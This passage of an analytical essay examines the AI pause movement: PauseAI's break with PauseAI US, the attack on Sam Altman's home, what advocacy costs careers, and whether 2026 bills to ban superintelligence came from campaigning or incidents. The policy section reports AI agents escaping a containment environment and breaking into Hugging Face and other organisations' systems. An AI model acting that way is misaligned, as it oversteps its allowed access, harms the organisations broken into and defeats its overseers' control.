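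Elmore has also publicly shamed advocacy's opponents. When Joe Carlsmith, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, announced that he was joining Anthropic, she posted one word, "Sellout", according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*. She repeated the charge to Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, and said that nobody could be serious about safety and work there. If enough people agreed with her, safety researchers would risk their reputations by joining an AI company, as campaigners once did by protesting outside one.

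### PauseAI breaks with PauseAI US

In the second half of 2026, the international PauseAI federation publicly withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership. According to the letter reproduced in *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, PauseAI accepted criticism of harmful actions but condemned attacks on people's character, which it considered incompatible with nonviolence. It said the movement would not win "by vilifying the people we're trying to bring to the table". It also thought the AI safety community was beginning to favour a pause, and it wanted to make it easy for people to change their minds.

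Elmore had already rejected this view of persuasion. In a post on X that a commenter quoted, she said it was wrong to work for the AI companies, to defend them, or to have friends with a stake in what they are doing. She wrote that "there is no 'right' way to deliver this vital critique" because people doing wrong do not want to hear it. She had also said that her posts represented the outlook of PauseAI US, so the federation could not easily treat them as private opinions.

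Elmore argues, in one commenter's summary, that confrontation is justified because the world is in an emergency and people find polite criticism too easy to ignore. On this account, an angry exchange may be the first step toward changing someone's mind, and public criticism of individuals also brings in donations and recruits. Those gains make it harder to assess what advocates lost overall, because a post that loses Elmore a friend may also bring her organisation a new member.

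Dave Kasten, who works on AI safety and was one of the people she had criticised, described "an ongoing pattern of harassing, psychologizing, and oddly Bible-quoting actions" toward him. He said she had repeatedly attacked him for going to a conference that Anthropic employees also attended, and had compared him to a defender of slavery. Someone who had read some of the exchange replied that she was reacting to a post in which Kasten seemed to endorse the companies' behaviour. Kasten said the post was a joke and that the reply didn't address the slavery comparison.

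Eliezer Yudkowsky took the federation's side. He wrote that in its place he would be "frantic to sever ties with PauseAI US" and would probably change his organisation's name to do it. When another commenter pressed him, he added that he did not endorse every argument in the letter.

Many readers who disliked Elmore's conduct also objected to the letter's reasoning. They thought it absurd to treat criticism of someone's character as a kind of violence, since people need to judge whether the heads of AI companies are trustworthy. One suggested that organisations should report what companies have promised and done, and let individual members draw conclusions about the people in charge. Another suspected that PauseAI had stated a broad rule because a detailed account of Elmore's behaviour would have looked petty. If so, the rule described the real complaint poorly, and it may make it awkward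 for PauseAI to call an executive dishonest in future.

Her supporters valued her for going further than they would. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and volunteers for PauseAI US, thought she sometimes judged people without explaining her reasons well enough, but he said her example gave him room to be blunter. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect, in which an extreme group makes a moderate one look more reasonable. A sceptic replied that harsh moral condemnation did not seem to have worked very well for animal advocates, though neither Shapira nor the sceptic offered figures.

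The fiercest exchange was about Elmore's proposal to try AI developers after a disaster, as the Allies tried Nazi leaders at Nuremberg. One critic took this as a call for state violence, and warned that safety researchers inside the companies would stop helping campaigners who hoped to prosecute them. Others objected to punishing people under laws that did not exist when they acted. Her defenders answered that civilised societies use trials instead of violence, and that existing laws against reckless endangerment might already apply. A reader of military strategy made a more practical objection. He or she thought that an opponent with no way to retreat will fight harder, which would give AI researchers who expect prison after a pause another reason to oppose one.

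### What the dispute did to PauseAI's fundraising

The dispute had already reached PauseAI's finances in June, when Fournes and da Rui published their funding appeal. Kasten, the commenter who complained that the appeal hardly mentioned the US group, said in the discussion of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* that he would never give PauseAI US a dollar while Elmore was associated with it. He said he would not give the federation one either while it kept the same name and failed to explain how closely the two groups had once worked together.

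Alvaro, a PauseAI US employee, replied that the group's top priority was arranging for volunteers to meet congressional staff in their home districts, and he agreed with Elmore that joining an AI company was morally wrong. Another commenter called this a dishonest deflection because it ignored Kasten's actual complaint. Da Rui promised that Fournes, who was on leave and knew the history better, would answer. PauseAI had only a few months' money left, and its staff were spending part of their fundraising campaign dealing with complaints about another organisation's behaviour.

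Kasten had asked both groups several times to condemn the attacks, and he said they refused, so the federation's later break with Elmore was a considerable change. It came too late to prevent all the damage. One reader of the letter had disliked PauseAI for perhaps more than a year because of the US group's actions. But another thought less of PauseAI after reading its reasons for leaving.

The complaint did not put everyone off Elmore. After Kasten told potential donors to look at her posts, one of them read many of them and liked much of what he read. He thought she made people confront uncomfortable questions about their friends at AI companies. He was considering donating to PauseAI US, partly because a group so hostile to Anthropic seemed unlikely to get much money from Anthropic employees.

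A LessWrong commenter made a more serious claim, that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had blocked all funding for advocacy and for anything resembling a call for violence, even a joke in which a fictional character advocates it. The commenter said that the fund had told PauseAI this, and that it had made PauseAI's leaders overcautious. But the fund supported MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, so the rule must be newer or narrower than the commenter suggests. If something like it exists, the federation had a financial reason as well as a moral one to distance itself from Elmore.

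PauseAI may also have had a reputation problem of its own. A commenter from CeSIA supported funding the group but noted that the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence had attracted far more support than a similar one from PauseAI. CeSIA's own survey had found that people agree AI should slow down or pause, so the commenter wondered whether they did not want to associate with PauseAI, or whether advocacy groups have lower status than research groups. Fournes replied partly that ControlAI, another group in the comparison, had about ten times PauseAI's budget. A famous or well-funded organisation can collect more signatures for the same demand, so the difference does not prove that people find protesters embarrassing.

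### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Altman's house in San Francisco. The suspect, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama, then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Reporters soon linked him to PauseAI's Discord server, where an account attributed to him had written in December 2025, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

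PauseAI condemned the attack and said that Moreno-Gama had never been a member. He had joined the server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. Elmore stressed that this was the federation's public server and that PauseAI US organises its volunteers elsewhere. Stop AI's leaders said he had joined their online forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. They said they told him it would, and that he stopped posting several months before the attack.

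These statements come from groups with a strong interest in distancing themselves from him, though PauseAI's figures are specific enough for police to check. The statements suggest that he was on the edge of the movement, but they do not rule out that he took its arguments seriously.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised these groups, told Goldman that people can radicalise anxious young followers by insisting that extinction is near, even if they never mention violence. She named Yudkowsky and his book. She said of Elmore, "She's never advocating violence, but is raising the stakes about doom." Mauro Lubrano, the specialist in anti-technology extremism, thought it wrong to blame such acts on the mere existence of campaign groups. He suggested that people who feel ignored are more likely to turn to violence, citing the Luddites as an example.

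Weiss-Blatt's warning is psychologically plausible, but it doesn't settle whether advocates should speak, because if the danger is real, people need to hear about it even though a few may react badly. The warning is a better argument for careful wording. A campaigner who says time is running out can also tell frightened people what to do next. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, defended continuing to organise in roughly this way. She wanted to "give people something other than violence to do".

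Elmore flew to Washington to prepare a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and when she landed, reporters were asking her about a firebombing. She said she felt "really smeared" by the connection. Some Stop AI members also worried about what people would now think of them.

In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers reported to police that Sam Kirchner, one of Stop AI's two founders, had threatened to murder people at the company's offices. Kirchner had allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, another of the group's leaders, during a dispute in which Kirchner reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Hall may therefore have suffered violence because of his advocacy. Kirchner then disappeared, and was still missing when Altman's house was attacked. The other founder, Guido Reichstadter, spent time in jail that December for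 allegedly breaching a court order to stay away from OpenAI. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025.

Elmore had expelled Kirchner and Reichstadter from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law, but people kept confusing PauseAI with Stop AI, the group they founded. One effective altruist blamed PauseAI after activists interrupted a talk and called the speaker a murderer, then learned from a friend that the activists were from Stop AI. Elmore complained that Stop AI's founders had practically stolen her group's name.

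The attack does not seem to have ruined the pause groups. The Future of Life Institute announced its grant to PauseAI US a month later, although it may have made the decision before April, and many volunteers joined PauseAI that autumn. But some people may have decided not to join or donate because of the publicity, and the groups would never have heard from them.

### Did the founders gain while organisers paid?

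The book made Yudkowsky and Soares much better known, which also made them easier to blame. Critics link Yudkowsky by name to a crime committed by a stranger, and even allies hold him responsible for the movement's image. In *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, an autumn 2026 interview with Shapira, Elmore said that his public behaviour damaged the cause's reputation and made it "difficult for me to do AI safety work in the public eye".

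Her complaint about Yudkowsky resembles Kasten's about her, and the federation's. Each thought someone else in the movement was damaging a reputation they all shared. A well-known person can often win new admirers after offending old ones, but organisers working for the same cause or under the same name also have to deal with the people who were offended.

Elmore did gain the interest from Congress that she had wanted for years. About four days after Coxon's resignation, PauseAI US took volunteers to meet their representatives in Washington, and she found congressional offices far more receptive than before. Staff wanted details and examples of legislation. A few weeks earlier, an aide had told Shapira and another volunteer that a treaty was out of the question. After the resignation, staff asked them how much money the government should give its AI safety institute. Elmore said she could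 hardly believe "how vindicated we've been in such a short time". These are advocates' impressions of their own meetings, but the budget question was at least more useful than the questions they had heard before.

Volunteers with ordinary jobs had less at stake. One founding director of PauseAI's Australian chapter, who works in IT automation, spent about six hours writing a first email to a politician, then met a staff member who said that frontier AI was not the politician's department and that no constituent had ever raised the subject. The volunteer left "confused and demoralised". Another founding director, a maths teacher with no political connections, has found that writing to politicians works, but far too slowly.

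Neither of them reported losing work over it. A school has little reason to care what its maths teacher thinks of Anthropic, whereas an alignment researcher may apply for a job there. People whose colleagues do not work in AI can therefore campaign with little risk to their careers, which may help to explain why so many of PauseAI's volunteers came from outside the field. Some also gained a community, whereas Elmore had lost hers by joining the same cause. A software developer who joined in early 2026 said that a talk from PauseAI's first conference had given him hope and that members had welcomed him.

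Full-time organisers who were not famous probably lost the most. Fournes spent two years without pay, and Miller suspended a doctorate to run a chapter that nearly ran out of money. They could not rely on savings like MIRI's or sell a book, and they had given up the regular jobs that protect part-time volunteers. Fournes is now a paid chief executive, so that loss was at least partly temporary, but organisers who never got a paid post are harder to find.

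### Why nobody knows the usual cost

These cases cannot show how much advocacy usually harms careers and reputations, because they leave out the people whom the risk deterred. A researcher who commented on Elmore's June 2025 post said that every policy professional they met was "infinitely scared to ever say extinction risk, pause, or anything like this". A former OpenAI employee admitted to struggling with the same lack of courage, and said that the companies had made it uncool to say that AI might kill everyone. Even Gates's November 2026 roundup of grassroots groups had a second author who chose to stay anonymous. These examples suggest that people expect speaking out to harm them, but do not show whether it would have.

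The visible cases could understate the risk of campaigning, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 100 people consider campaigning, and 60 of them would lose their jobs if they did, while the other 40 would lose nothing. If 50 of the 60 foresee this and keep quiet, and everyone else campaigns, 10 of the 50 campaigners will lose their jobs. Anyone who studied only the campaigners would put the risk at 20%, when it was 60% for the whole group.

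Published stories add a bias in the other direction, because people with a grievance have more reason to write about it. If all 10 campaigners who lost their jobs publish an account, but only 10 of the 40 who kept theirs do, half the accounts will describe a lost job, even though only 20% of campaigners lost one. The share of accounts is close to 60% only because of the numbers chosen for this example.

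People also misremember things, particularly in a quarrel. In the discussion of PauseAI's letter, one commenter realised that their accusation against Elmore was about somebody else. Another wrote that Elmore had refused to work with Shapira again after their first protest, then added that, according to Shapira, the two had made up. Both commenters corrected themselves publicly, but a similar mistake may go unnoticed in the private conversations where people often decide whom to hire.

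There is also no comparison group. To attribute a lost job to advocacy, one would have to know how often similar people lose jobs while doing other work. Abram Demski, for example, stayed in research and still lost his salary when MIRI stopped paying for his team.

A proper study would enrol people before they decided whether to become advocates, for example when they asked for careers advice or applied for a fellowship. It would track their income, job offers, grants, invitations and any threats for several years, whatever they decided. If a funder ranked applicants for campaigning grants by score, researchers could compare those who narrowly won one with those who narrowly missed out, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. Researchers would need private interviews to learn who had wanted to speak out but decided against it.

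An experiment could test more directly whether the fear of career damage is justified. Researchers could send employers pairs of job applications that were identical except that one mentioned volunteering for PauseAI and the other mentioned a charity unrelated to AI. AI companies, universities and think tanks might respond differently from one another. Surveys like CeSIA's measure public support for slowing AI, but a manager who sincerely supports a slowdown could still prefer not to hire someone who had protested outside the office.

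## Did the advocacy change policy, or did events?

The campaigners who gave up jobs and friends wanted to change government policy. By December 2026 neither the United States nor Britain had banned superintelligence or paused AI development, but legislators in both had introduced bills to do so. Both bills became public in early September, six or seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Campaigners had been asking for such laws since long before the disclosure, so it is unclear whether their advocacy or the attack prompted the bills.

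### What politicians had done by December 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. Miotti points out that Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed. The group is unusually broad, but signing a statement doesn't commit anyone to voting for a law.

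Five months later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop the construction of AI data centres. The U.S. Senate text, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would ban building or upgrading them until Congress passed laws that require government approval of AI products before release, share the profits with workers, and protect nearby communities from pollution and higher electricity bills. A moratorium would slow AI by limiting computing power, but the text mentions superintelligence only in quotations.

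Sanders went further on 3 September, when he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

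In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. The bill would ban superintelligence in Britain, let the government restrict "precursors" that might lead to it, and commit Britain to seeking a worldwide ban. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government refused, but Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that it was exploring narrower measures.

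| Date | Measure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Statement on superintelligence | An open letter with no legal force |
| March 2026 | US data centre moratorium bill | Not law; lapses when the new Congress meets in January 2027 |
| 3 September 2026, introduced on 23 September | US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not law; lapses when the new Congress meets in January 2027 |
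| 8 September 2026 | UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | No government support; second reading due on 13 November, outcome unclear |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord with six technology companies | In effect, but voluntary |

Sobel's bill has little chance of becoming law, even if MPs did debate it in November. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that bills of this kind very rarely pass because Parliament gives them so little time.

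The US midterm elections somewhat improved the prospects of the American bills. Democrats won control of Congress, Chow (2026) reported in TIME's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. Before the election, Sanders and Casar had said their ban should be a top priority if Democrats won, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. But they will have to reintroduce the bill, and Donald Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, including many Republicans.

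In September, Trump told the United Nations that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". Common Dreams thought he did not know that the word has a specific meaning, since he also wanted government documents to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". His administration's measures rely on companies' cooperation. In June he signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share new models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. He also signed an accord with six technology companies that covers internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press reported under the headline *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

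### Did voters ask for a ban?

Campaigners had some reason to be pleased with the midterms. Several industry-funded super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums, had tried to elect politicians friendly to AI. One spent $4.8 million backing Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, who lost. Most of the other Republicans these groups backed also lost, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

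But Republicans lost almost everywhere that night, so some of these candidates would have lost even if nobody had mentioned AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, Politico, 2026) describes national conditions that favoured Democrats strongly enough for them to win even in Texas. It also describes winners who campaigned on unease about data centres, which is different from fear of extinction. The exit poll combined AI and data centres in one question, so it can't distinguish voters who fear superintelligence from voters who fear higher electricity bills.

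Local ballot measures against data centres mostly passed, but the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cautions that 21 of the successful ones were in Ohio. Some measures banned data centres outright, while others only changed zoning or approval rules. Pause campaigners can work with voters who dislike data centres, but they cannot assume that all of them support a pause.

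### What happened in the summer of 2026

The Hugging Face attack was the most serious of several incidents. OpenAI later admitted that its agents had also got into four other publicly available services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, and Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company.

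Sanders's office described all of this as AI escaping human control. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) distinguishes between OpenAI's agents, which broke out of an environment meant to contain them, and Anthropic's models, which could reach the internet because Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood each other. The OpenAI case is therefore much better evidence that developers can't contain their systems. A legislator may reasonably find the Anthropic case worrying too, since real organisations suffered a break-in in both cases.

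The heads of AI companies also made it easier to argue for limits. After Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for a slower pace. Both bills were already public by then, so these calls cannot have prompted them. But the March bill cites older remarks by Dario Amodei, who was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did, and by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said he would support a pause on similar terms. In his September announcement, Sanders also held the companies to their earlier promises to stop if their systems became too dangerous.

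### What the order of events can tell us

The incidents can't explain what happened before July. The 2025 statement, a January debate in the House of Lords and the March bill all came earlier. Parallel Parliament (2026) records that a peer in the debate urged the government to recognise that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent its development in Britain, and to champion an international agreement against it. These are essentially ControlAI's demands. But the peer had first spoken on the subject decades earlier, after reading a book by an Oxford astrophysicist, so a recent campaign did not create the peer's interest.

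ControlAI had probably written the British bill, its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, before the attack as well. The text is undated, but a copy appears to have been online in May 2026. In June, Miotti wrote in Persuasion that more than 150 legislators in Britain and Canada were warning about extinction and calling for binding limits.

Advocacy alone is a weaker explanation for what happened in September. Sanders's staff had quoted the 2025 statement in the data centre bill by March, but he did not propose a ban on superintelligence until after the attack. When he did, he cited the attack at length and quoted messages that the agents had sent one another. The timing fits the reason he gave, though politicians don't always give their real reasons.

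Other legislators responded to the same incidents by asking for less. Earlier in September, a bipartisan group of ten House members urged their leaders to fast-track existing bills on AI oversight, citing agents that had escaped controlled environments. Perhaps the incidents persuaded legislators to act, and campaigners persuaded a few of them to seek a ban. The comparison is rough, though, because Sanders was already further from the political centre and more hostile to technology companies than most of his colleagues.

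### Who wrote the bills?

In Britain, advocacy clearly shaped Sobel's bill, because ControlAI drafted it. Without ControlAI, he might still have introduced a bill, but the text would have been different. Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that he had also joined more than 125 parliamentarians in supporting ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI.

ControlAI's part in the American bill is smaller and harder to establish. It advised on the bill, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish summary of a TIME article. Miotti says his staff spent months sharing their own draft with congressional offices of both parties. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had also helped brief Sanders by April. A hostile column, Townhall's *You Won't Believe Where Bernie Sanders’ Anti-AI Bill Was Actually Written* (2026), reprints a claim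 that ControlAI drafted the American bill in London. That claim goes beyond the evidence, since TIME described ControlAI as the author of the British bill and only a consultant on the American one.

The wording of the bills gives some further clues. ControlAI's British text defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the human authorities. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* uses a similar test, which covers AI capable of disempowering humanity or undermining the US government. Unlike ControlAI's definition, it also covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks.

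Both bills also combine a national ban, an authority to enforce it and a push for a global agreement. This resemblance is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because anyone who wanted to ban superintelligence would need someone to enforce the ban and a way to stop other countries from building it, and would probably arrive at the same three parts.

The September bill seems to combine ControlAI's ban on superintelligence with Sanders's earlier moratorium, though only the people who drafted it could confirm that. Miotti says his draft would ban superintelligence while letting other AI development continue, so the bill's pause on advanced AI does not seem to have come from ControlAI. Sanders had already proposed in March to stop building data centres until the government could approve AI products.

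The campaigners' words appear most directly in the March bill, whose findings quote both the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause and the 2025 statement. But the findings also include predictions about lost jobs, an executive's forecast of constant surveillance and the size of a data centre in Louisiana. The quotations show that Sanders's staff found the letters useful, but they don't show that the letters changed his mind.

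### Can anyone divide the credit?

It may be impossible to say how much of the result was due to advocacy and how much to events, because each probably made the other more effective. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a US senator proposing a ban in 2026 was 1% with neither campaigners nor incidents, 10% with campaigners alone, 15% with incidents alone and 60% with both. Removing the campaigners would have cut the chance by 45 percentage points, and removing the incidents would have cut it by 50. Those cuts add up to 95 points, although campaigners and incidents together raised the chance by only 59.

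One standard way of dividing the credit, called the Shapley value, averages the effect of adding a cause first and adding it last:

campaigners: (9 + 45) / 2 = 27 points

incidents: (14 + 50) / 2 = 32 points

These do add up to 59. Nobody knows the real figures, but if they were similar to these, it would be true both that most of the increase depended on the campaigners and that most of it depended on the incidents.

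If pollsters had asked similar samples the same question every month, a jump in late July would suggest that the attack changed people's minds, while a steady rise from 2023 would better fit the campaigners' account. The midterm exit poll and ControlAI's 2023 survey can't be compared because they asked different questions in different countries. Even perfect polling wouldn't show whether legislators were following public opinion or had made up their own minds after a briefing.

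### PauseAI UK's results in Parliament

PauseAI UK has tried to influence Parliament directly, with modest results so far. In August 2025, more than 60 British politicians signed its open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The company had not let the government's AI Security Institute test one of its models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, before release. A couple of months later, it let the institute test the next major version in advance. The letter may have helped, but Google could have had other reasons, and one change of practice is limited evidence.

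In October 2025 the group held a screening in Parliament of a documentary about a Californian AI bill. Joseph Miller, the group's director, wrote that the screening had helped inform MPs and peers about possible legislation. When Michaël Trazzi, who made the film, asked how many of them had come, Miller said two MPs, one peer and four or five parliamentary staff.

A debate in Westminster Hall that December did more for the group, although MPs can only discuss a subject there, not change the law. PauseAI UK proposed the debate, sent a memo to every MP and drafted some of the speeches. Miller believes that three MPs used its notes. One of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later tabled the group's proposed amendment to a cyber security bill. Another, Ben Lake, didn't table it but kept in touch. This is evidence that the group had access to MPs, but any MP can table an amendment, and most amendments from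 MPs outside the government fail.

Britain's bill to ban superintelligence came from ControlAI's professional lobbyists rather than PauseAI's marchers. Before September, PauseAI UK's marches had drawn a few hundred people at most. That gave an MP little reason to sponsor a bill, even if, as PauseAI's leaders could argue, politicians act on a briefing only when they expect voters to care.

The government has changed its position even less. Asked about superintelligence in late 2025, a minister said there was considerable uncertainty but the possibility "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In September 2026, after the incidents, the government opposed Sobel's ban. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that it also rejected an emergency "kill switch" for AI models. Ministers had not yet adopted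 binding limits, despite the campaigning and the incidents.

### What changed Erik Hoel's mind

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and essayist, has described how he came to want political action. In a September 2026 essay in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, he urged voters and their representatives to take control from the AI companies immediately. He had worried about AI for years, but grew more sceptical after GPT-4 appeared because he used the models regularly and found them poor writers and thinkers. For a while he cared more about what AI would do to art and education.

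Hoel says the summer of 2026 changed this. AI systems solved some of the greatest open problems in mathematics, agents broke into other companies' computers, and developers began training large groups of agents whose reasoning people could not read. He also admits he was wrong about whether the models would keep improving. He still has doubts, because computers can check the answers in mathematics and programming, and AI might progress more slowly in other fields. But he no longer thinks this uncertainty justifies waiting.

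Hoel attributes his change of mind almost entirely to events and does not credit any campaign. Yet he already knew the argument for extinction risk and had written about it himself. People in the pause movement have told him that his earlier essays brought them into it. Someone who had never heard the argument might have read the same news and concluded only that AI companies need better computer security. Hoel is also only one writer, and politicians may change their minds for different reasons.

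### Could a pause do harm?

If advocates do start to change policy, whether a pause would make people safer will matter a great deal. The most common objection is that a pause would let China win. Townhall's columnist complains that Sanders wants restrictions while the United States is racing to lead "the century's most consequential technology". Advocates reply that they want a worldwide ban and that superintelligence would endanger everyone, whoever built it. That reply defends a treaty better than it defends the American bill, which would stop American companies immediately and leave negotiators to persuade China afterwards.

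Miotti responds to this problem by pointing to the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Satellites can spot large data centres. The United States and its allies could therefore slow a Chinese project while they negotiated. Sanders's March bill would ban chip exports to countries without comparable laws. How well this would work depends on how much China could do with the chips it already has and how quickly it could learn to make its own.

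Developers might also move to friendlier countries. The Cato Institute cites Google's $15 billion data centre expansion in Malaysia as an example of what may follow when American communities reject data centres. Export controls could discourage this too, but only if governments applied them as strictly to American firms as to Chinese ones.

Another worry is that a pause would only delay progress and then make it more sudden. Suppose a treaty fixed the largest permitted training run for five years. If a dollar meanwhile came to buy twice as much computation every two years, and better methods halved the computation needed every year, then a developer with the same budget could do the equivalent of

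2^2.5 × 2^5 ≈ 180

of the old runs on the day the treaty ended. Without the treaty that increase would have come in smaller steps, giving people time to notice problems and adapt.

Governments could avoid much of this jump by raising the limit gradually. They could also stop companies from building up large stocks of chips, or restrict research into better methods, as MIRI's draft treaty would. But these measures all require governments to keep control for the whole period. Miotti expects methods and chips to improve, and thinks that within a few years superintelligence could need so few resources that nobody could monitor its development. He sees this as a reason to hurry, but it is also a reason to doubt that a ban would last long enough for researchers to solve alignment.

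A pause could also become a partisan cause. The American bill's sponsors are an independent senator on the left and the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and they present it as a fight against "oligarchs". After the midterms, Casar urged the new House majority to protect Americans from "AI billionaires". That language may help with Democratic voters, but a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate and will fail if Republicans see a ban as a left-wing project.

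Some evidence suggests that this has not happened yet. Bannon signed the 2025 statement, the British letter had signatories from most of the main parties, and Vice President J.D. Vance has told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". A Republican lobbyist told Miller and colleagues at Politico that her party's promise to beat China in AI "did not resonate at all" where it needed to. If other Republicans agree with her, they have an electoral reason to change course, though the race with China could matter even if voters don't care about it.

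Finally, a pause would deprive people of any benefits of better AI. Persuasion's sceptic, who had already raised the example of vaccines, adds that AI might help to prevent asteroid strikes, climate change or the collapse of supply chains. He still wants governments to test and approve the more powerful systems. The size of the loss depends on the proposal. Under ControlAI's draft, people would lose only what superintelligence could provide, whereas the American pause would hold back all advanced AI until a new department had written its rules, which could take years.

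Townhall's columnist also feared that the American bill would catch familiar technologies that outperform humans only at narrow tasks. This was a fair complaint about the early summary, which used the phrase "broad range of domains or tasks". When the sponsors introduced the bill, they described superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", according to the press release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A chess program or a system that predicts protein shapes would clearly fall outside that description.

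### Had the advocates considered this before they acted?

Katja Grace set out the argument about reckless competitors in December 2022, before any of the pause groups existed. In his 2023 TIME article, Yudkowsky asked for a worldwide halt because he thought a national one would fail. MIRI also decided early to accept the benefits lost by halting, since it expected the alternative to be extinction.

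The first campaigners recommended a policy before anyone had worked out in detail how to enforce it. MIRI's team circulated its draft treaty, with its answer to the problem of improving methods, in late 2025, about two and a half years after Yudkowsky had asked governments for a halt. PauseAI's leaders published their list of ways the movement could go wrong in June 2026, three years after its first protest. That order is normal for a political movement, and few people would have funded detailed treaty work in 2023, when hardly anyone was asking for a treaty.

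Newer volunteers had even less time to study the question. Most people who applied to PauseAI in the week of Coxon's warning probably had not examined chip supply chains or Senate majorities first and were trusting that someone else had.
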